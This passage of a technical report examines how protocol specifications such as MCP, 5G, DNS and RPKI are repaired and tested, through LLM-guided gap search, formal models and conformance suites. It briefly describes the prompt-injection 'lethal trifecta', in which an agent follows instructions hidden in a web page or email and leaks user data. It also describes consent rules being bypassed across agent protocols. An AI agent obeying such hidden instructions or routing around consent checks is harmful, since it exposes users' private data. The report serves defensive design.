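Thomson would go further and keep only MUST, arguing that the other keywords are redundant or hide problems. For example, if a sender may omit a field, every receiver must handle messages without it. In the 644 recent RFCs he found that cite the keyword definitions, MUST appears 17,327 times and its exact synonym SHALL only 810. Authors could therefore easily drop SHALL, but the counts don't show that readers would follow MUST more faithfully. In MCP's SDKs, developers omitted unconditional MUSTs about as often as everything else.

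### What repairs have cost

Most advice on wording helps only before publication. Afterwards, a repair has to work alongside software that follows the old text.

| Documented fault | Repair | Cost to existing users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH's `without-password` was misleading | A clearer synonym, with the old name still accepted | None from the name, though a check rewritten in the same change had a bug |
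| libcurl's `VERIFYHOST` treated `true` as 1 | An error for 1, and later the same meaning as 2 | Some programs got an error; newer versions give no warning that older ones are unsafe |
| Receivers applied DMARC's `pct` inconsistently | A yes-or-no tag, `t` | Newer receivers apply the full policy for domains that still publish `pct=0` |
| Domain owners wrote 1 for CAA's critical flag | A clearer RFC; Let's Encrypt also accepts 1 | Some owners who had written 1 couldn't get certificates |
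| Cookies without `SameSite` had no protection | Chrome treats them as `Lax` | Some logins and embedded pages broke |
| Android's `exported` depended on another field | Developers must write a value | Updated apps don't install without one |
| Internet Explorer sent Do Not Track by default | Microsoft dropped the default | People who had relied on it stopped sending the signal |
| proto3 confused false with unset | The `optional` label | Adding it to an existing field can force clients and servers to update together |
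| Resolvers disagreed about DNSSEC's CD bit | A recommendation always to set it, which BIND's developers rejected | Some lookups fail although another server has a good answer |
| HTTP requests could have two lengths | Servers must close the connection afterwards | Senders that use both headers have to reconnect |
| RPKI validators had to accept bad certificates | Current validators refuse them, but the RFC is unchanged | Operators with expired certificates can't deliver updates |

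OpenSSH's synonym caused little disruption because every old configuration kept its meaning. Changing what a missing or existing value means is more disruptive, even when the new meaning is safer. W3C advises measuring how websites use a feature before changing it, including uses that depend on bugs. It recommends making the change only if the benefit significantly outweighs the harm.

Giving a new rule its own identifier avoids changing the old rule, but this only helps if receivers recognise the new identifier. RFC 8360 did this for its more tolerant RPKI validation rules, which were meant to make RPKI more resilient. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that if RIPE NCC adopted these rules for its own certificate, networks using rpki-client or Fort would reject everything beneath that certificate. This would remove RPKI protection from a large part of the internet.

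### Hint or contract?

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also have to decide whether to add a field they may be unable to change later. In March 2026 the project published five tentative questions for anyone proposing a new annotation. Applying them to the existing `readOnlyHint` annotation shows how they work.

| Question | Answer for `readOnlyHint` |
|---|---|
| What client behaviour does it enable? | A host can skip the confirmation prompt |
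| Does it need trust to be useful? | Yes, because a false label could remove a prompt that the user needed |
| Could `_meta` handle it instead? | Not for hosts and servers from different makers |
| Does it help reason about combinations? | Only a little |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | A hint, though skipping a prompt depends on its being true |

The first question came from a maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, who couldn't see how a client would behave differently when given some proposed annotations. If the client's behaviour wouldn't change, the field probably doesn't belong in the protocol. On trust, the blog contrasts `readOnlyHint` with `title`, a tool's display name, which is just a bad label if it is dishonest.

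`_meta` holds private fields, which a company can use when it runs both the server and the client. It also lets designers try an idea before proposing it for everyone. But an ordinary host won't recognise a private field, so it can't use one to decide whether to show a prompt.

The question about combinations draws on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow instructions hidden in a web page or email and leak the user's data. An email search tool can be correctly marked read-only, because it changes nothing, and still supply the private data. `openWorldHint` is more useful here than a read-only flag because a host can use it to identify tools that reach outside parties.

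The most important distinction is between a hint and a contract. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong, while a contract has to be true, so something other than the server's description must enforce it. `readOnlyHint` can help a host sort tools or decide which ones deserve attention. A company that needs a guarantee that a tool can't write should give the tool read-only access to the data, which applies regardless of how the tool is labelled.

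The maintainers based these five questions on their experience and expect to revise them. None covers which value is cautious or what a client should assume when the field is absent, so a new annotation could pass all five and still have the same problem as `destructiveHint`.

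## How can a specification be tested before implementations diverge?

The five questions for new MCP annotations depend on people noticing what a proposal leaves out. Testing can catch some of what they miss, and a specification is easiest to fix before independent programmers have implemented it. The table lists four testing methods, starting with the one that can begin earliest.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it misses |
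|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the text with a language model | A draft | Gaps and forks | An unknown number of gaps and forks, and all coding errors |
| Formal model | A draft and an expert | Sequences of events that break a stated property | Properties nobody stated, and mistakes in translating the prose |
| Conformance suite | One implementation | Departures from rules that have a test | Cases with no rule or no test |
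| Differential testing | Two implementations | Cases that they handle differently | Mistakes that they share |

### Searching for rules that nobody wrote

Gaps are hard to search for because there is no sentence to find. When Dang and colleagues simply asked language models to list what a 5G specification left open, the models kept returning one complaint, that an optional field might be absent, for field after field. The researchers therefore built SpecLens, a program that breaks the search into small questions about states and messages:

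1. SpecLens takes one procedure, such as ending a phone's connection, and gathers the clauses that it refers to.
2. The model looks for transitions where the text leaves open when a rule applies or what happens next. If messages can overlap or a program can retry, the model also looks for missing rules about order and about what must eventually happen.
3. The model labels each finding as a gap or a fork.
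4. The model lists two to four behaviours that the text allows, and writes out the small part of the state machine that they involve.
5. Ordinary code compares those behaviours and drops the finding if they all lead to the same visible result.
6. SpecLens drafts a test that would show which behaviour an implementation follows.

The fifth step stops the model from grading its own findings.

Dang and colleagues ran SpecLens, using GPT-5.4 mini as the model, on 36 procedures in six mobile-network protocols. It produced 197 findings. For 40, the researchers read the code of two 5G programs and saw that they handled the case differently. Two experts checked the other 157 against the specifications and both accepted 145, bringing the total to 185 of 197, or 94 per cent. The 40 are weaker evidence of unclear text, since two programs can also differ because one breaks a clear rule. Without them,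 the rate is still 92 per cent.

Of the 145 findings that both experts accepted, 105 were forks and 40 were gaps. In 95 of the 145, the text did not define the effect of a message (the state the program ends up in, what it sends, or what it cleans up). Drafters could therefore fix nearly two-thirds of these faults by stating what happens after each message.

### One stale session, two outcomes

SpecLens's last step leads to differential testing, in which Dang and colleagues ran its tests on OpenAirInterface and srsRAN. The two programs behaved differently in 60 cases. In 32 of these they took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In 16 they ended up in different internal states, which only a later message revealed, and in 12 they sent different notifications. The 60 cases include findings from two other language models, so they aren't a subset of the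 197.

A phone can have several data sessions open at once, and the network core can tell a base station to release some of them by number. Suppose it lists session 5, which is active, and session 9, which has already ended. The specification has no rule for releasing a session that isn't active.

| | OpenAirInterface | srsRAN |
|---|---|---|
| Session 9 | Skips it | Rejects the whole instruction because of it |
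| Session 5 | Releases it | Ends it along with every other session |
| The phone | Stays connected | Loses its connection |

According to Dang and colleagues, live networks routinely produce stale session numbers. An attacker who could insert one might turn an ordinary release into a disconnection.

srsRAN's strictness hurts the user here, but in another case it helps. When a message pairs a phone's identifier with the wrong connection, srsRAN reports an error, while OpenAirInterface keeps both pairings, so later messages might reach the wrong phone. Neither tolerance nor strictness was reliably safer, which is a good reason to write the missing rules.

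Differential testing needs two working programs, so it can't prevent them from diverging, but it can reveal the difference before release. It misses mistakes that every program shares, as in the RPKI fuzzing study. It also finds differences that hardly matter. For example, when the researchers adapted SpecLens to DNS, they found that an update containing three changes raised a version number by one on two servers and by three on another. The RFCs allow any increase, so all three servers conform.

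### How much does the guidance help?

Dang and colleagues also gave whole specifications to two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without SpecLens. The models could write scripts and use tools freely. They produced 530 findings, of which only 244, or 46 per cent, were genuine gaps or forks. In another 185, the models treated freedom that the standard deliberately grants as a fault. In one of these, a model called a rule on priorities unclear while quoting the clause that leaves the matter to the network operator.

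The gap between 46 per cent for the unguided models and 94 per cent for SpecLens probably overstates the benefit of guidance. The experts who judged SpecLens's findings asked whether any statement in the specification settled the case, not whether the case had been left open deliberately. Some of the unguided models' 185 rejected findings might have passed that test, and if all of them had, those models would have scored 81 per cent. But guidance probably does help, because the audit of OpenAI's Model Spec also produced far fewer false reports once the model had to support each one with a concrete situation.

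Nobody knows how many gaps SpecLens misses, because there is no complete list to compare its findings with. Dang and colleagues ran it with three small models, and all three found the same gap only 5 to 17 per cent of the time, depending on how strictly the researchers matched the findings. This low overlap suggests that SpecLens misses many gaps. A standards group that used only one model would therefore miss problems that another would catch. Using several is affordable, since each finding cost 8 to 38 cents.

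SpecLens also read the 5G specifications one at a time, so it can't report when two documents are each complete but neither covers the hand-over between them. It may also report a gap that another document fills, which is a particular risk with DNS because its rules are spread over many RFCs.

### Why specifications are still written in prose

A formal model describes a protocol in a mathematical language that software can analyse. Its author also states a property, such as "the store never deletes a folder before the user has agreed". A program called a model checker then works through the possible sequences of events and reports any it finds that breaks the property. Writing the model is itself useful because the author has to decide what happens in each case, and often finds cases that the prose doesn't cover.

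Basin and colleagues describe several successes. Researchers analysed drafts of TLS 1.3 and found a behaviour that weakened authentication in some implementations, early enough to influence the final version. Another team modelled how 5G phones and networks agree on a key, and found a flaw that could have billed one customer for another's usage. For SIP, a protocol for internet calls, a document years in the making listed seven ways messages could cross in transit and cause confusion. A simple model revealed the same seven and 42 more. The standard diagrams in SIP documents showed every message arriving instantly, so readers couldn't see from them that messages might cross.

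Despite these results, standards groups rarely use formal models. Their members want to reach agreement quickly and leave room for companies to compete, and they find prose easier to read. The tools require training, and most of the successes came from people who had built the tool or knew it well. The tools also tend to use different languages, so researchers can't easily combine their models. The 5G team's work took several person-months, most of it spent understanding the specification.

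Many engineers also believe that writing something that roughly works and then debugging it is faster. Experiments at Bell Labs in the 1980s found the opposite, though Basin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single data point. Basin and colleagues also reject size and incompleteness as excuses for not writing a model, because a model can explicitly leave out details.

Formal models have limits. A checker tests only the properties that someone has stated, and protocol designers rarely write down everything they expect. Few tools can handle quantities, such as how a protocol performs most of the time. Security is even harder to check, because an attacker might use something outside the model. For example, one team implemented TLS 1.2 and proved that its code had certain security properties, but the proof didn't cover attacks that learn secrets from the timing of replies.

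Researchers tested QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, by combining a partial formal model with ordinary testing. The model defined which messages were legal, and a program generated random legal messages and sent them to real implementations. This method needs no second implementation, and it can produce messages that no current program sends but a future one might. It revealed many coding errors and a denial-of-service weakness that came from the draft standard itself.

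### Formal models of agent protocols

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied formal models to MCP and four other protocols for AI agents. They extracted 37 clauses from eight MCP documents and recorded whom each clause binds, how strongly, and whether it is ambiguous. They turned the clauses into a model in TLA+, a language for describing how systems change from step to step. The model distinguishes between actions the protocol permits, accidents such as an expired login, and an attacker's actions.

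They checked the models against 11 security principles of their own, including explicit consent for sensitive actions and failing closed after an error, and found 33 violations across the five protocols. A violation can mean that a program broke a rule, that the text was unclear, or that the protocol never required what the researchers think it should.

Zheng and Zhang label each violation by its cause: a missing or weak requirement, a program that breaks a clear rule, a mistake in the model, or an ambiguous text. The label for mistakes in the model is important because people still interpret the prose, and a modeller who picks one reading without noticing another hides the ambiguity. But the paper doesn't give the number of violations under each label, so readers can't tell how many of the 33 came from faults in the text.

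The researchers also modelled protocols working together. Of 21 properties that should still hold when the protocols are combined, 20 failed. In one pattern, an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol is carried out through another that has no consent rule. A reader who checked each specification separately could miss this.

Zheng and Zhang are withholding the full event sequences behind the 20 failures, and the tests that confirmed them in real software, until the affected developers have had time to respond. They mention 42 tests on SDKs and servers that confirmed violations, but elsewhere describe this testing as ongoing and give no specific findings. Readers can therefore assess the method but not yet most of the results. The models have only two or three agents each, so a property that holds in them might fail in a larger system.

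### What MCP's official tests cover

MCP has had an official conformance suite since January 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System*. The suite plays one side of a conversation and checks how the program on the other side responds. MCP's maintainers now also require tests for most changes to the protocol, and Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* sets out how this works. (An SEP is a proposal to change MCP.)

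Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a test, and a reference implementation that passes it, before a proposal that changes behaviour visible to another program can become final. The proposal's sponsor must make sure that a file lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, each with a check or a reason for having none. Failing a SHOULD produces only a warning. If a test contradicts the specification, the maintainers treat the test as wrong. The guidelines don't require the SDKs to support a proposal before it becomes final, so a test can exist before most SDK developers start work.

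The maintainers introduced the rule partly because tests written late had sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. A test needs an expected result, so its author may notice that a sentence has two readings while it is still easy to fix. This should work better for forks than for gaps, because the list begins with sentences that contain a requirement keyword, and a gap has no such sentence.

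The rule would have done little for `destructiveHint`. It doesn't apply to older parts of MCP, and the schema gives the flag's default without a requirement keyword. A sponsor could count the default as a requirement anyway, and volunteers can add tests for older features. But the suite checks messages, and a host that asks the user before deleting a folder sends the same tool call, once the user approves, as a host that doesn't ask. The rule lets sponsors leave out requirements that can't be checked from messages, such as what a client displays.

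### How 32 omissions passed 42 checks

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript SDKs with the November 2025 version of MCP. It confirmed 13 omissions in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. Seven appear in both, for a total of 25 distinct omissions. Each SDK passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite.

In every "conformance gap" that Sun and colleagues report, MCP has a rule that the SDK fails to enforce. The findings therefore show the limits of test suites, not ambiguity in the specification.

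In one example, a server asks the client's language model to write something. The request can include `costPriority`, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how much a low price matters. The Python SDK accepted 1001 because its code required a number but set no limits. The TypeScript SDK enforces the limits, so the two SDKs differ even though the rule is clear.

Tests of a running server miss this for several reasons:

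- The required tests mostly use valid messages. A priority of 0.5 gets the same response whether or not the SDK checks the range.
- This value travels from server to client. A test program that plays the client would receive it and never send it.
- A tester who does want to send an invalid value may be using a client built on the same SDK, which can refuse to send it.

The suite includes some tests that simulate attacks, according to *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses* (Carleton, 2026), a conference talk by the maintainer who leads the testing work. But somebody has to think of each attack and write a test for it, and the schema contains hundreds of small limits.

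MCPGuard tests the SDK without using a running server. It compares the machine-readable schema with the SDK's own definitions, then passes an invalid value directly to the SDK. The comparison produced 44 possible mismatches, of which 27 were real. For rules written in prose, a language model read the relevant code and suggested 39 omissions, but only five were confirmed on closer inspection. In one false alarm, the check that seemed to be missing was in another part of the SDK. People checked only a sample of Yang and colleagues' longer list of omissions, so Sun and colleagues' shorter list is more reliable.

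Most of the confirmed omissions involve the format of text, such as web addresses. In a few that would matter more for a safety flag, the SDK fills in a default when a field required by the schema is missing, so the application can't tell whether the sender supplied it. Making `confirm_delete` a required field wouldn't help a user whose file store relied on such an SDK.

Sun and colleagues also sent malformed web addresses to 32 public servers during the opening exchange, and all 32 accepted them. Of the 21 servers that supported a request for data, 15 rejected it when it contained a malformed identifier. Accepting a bad address is harmless if the server never uses it, so these results show how widespread the omissions are but not how dangerous. The SDKs' developers have reproduced the findings, and the researchers are withholding details until the flaws are fixed.

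### What a perfect score means

MCP grades its SDKs partly by their test results. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a pass rate of 100 per cent for Tier 1 and 80 per cent for Tier 2, with no minimum for Tier 3. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* listed TypeScript, Python, C# and Go in Tier 1. Ruby was in Tier 3 in March and has since joined them, according to Model Context Protocol. Python and TypeScript are both in Tier 1, so an SDK can evidently reach the top tier with omissions like those MCPGuard found.

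The score leaves out skipped tests, experimental features and disputed tests. In *Conformance evidence*, one library's record of its own results, the suite selected 50 server scenarios for the July 2026 specification but scored only 37, all of which the library passed. Nine of the other 13 failed because they tested an optional extension that the library had switched off. It is fair not to penalise the library for those failures, but readers could easily take a perfect score to mean that every test passed.

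A server score is also a poor guide to the client half of an SDK. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in August 2026 the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Nearly all the failures involved authorization, the part of MCP that controls who may connect to a server. The developers had already listed these failures as known problems.

As AI agents write more code, test suites may influence it more. GitHub (2026) recommends giving MCP's tests to its coding agent because they make the agent's work much easier to verify. That seems sensible, but an agent that works until the tests pass may be more likely to miss a rule that has no test.

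MCP's new release schedule gives developers some time to find unclear rules before a specification comes out. The project plans two releases a year, the next on 30 March 2027. Under its usual timetable, proposals and their tests must be final two and a half months before release. Trial versions of the Tier 1 SDKs follow a month later, and developers can then compare how independent teams have read the same text. They have about two weeks to do this, because ordinary clarifications can go in only until one month before release. After that, the maintainers will change the text only for a critical security problem or a fault serious enough to block the release.
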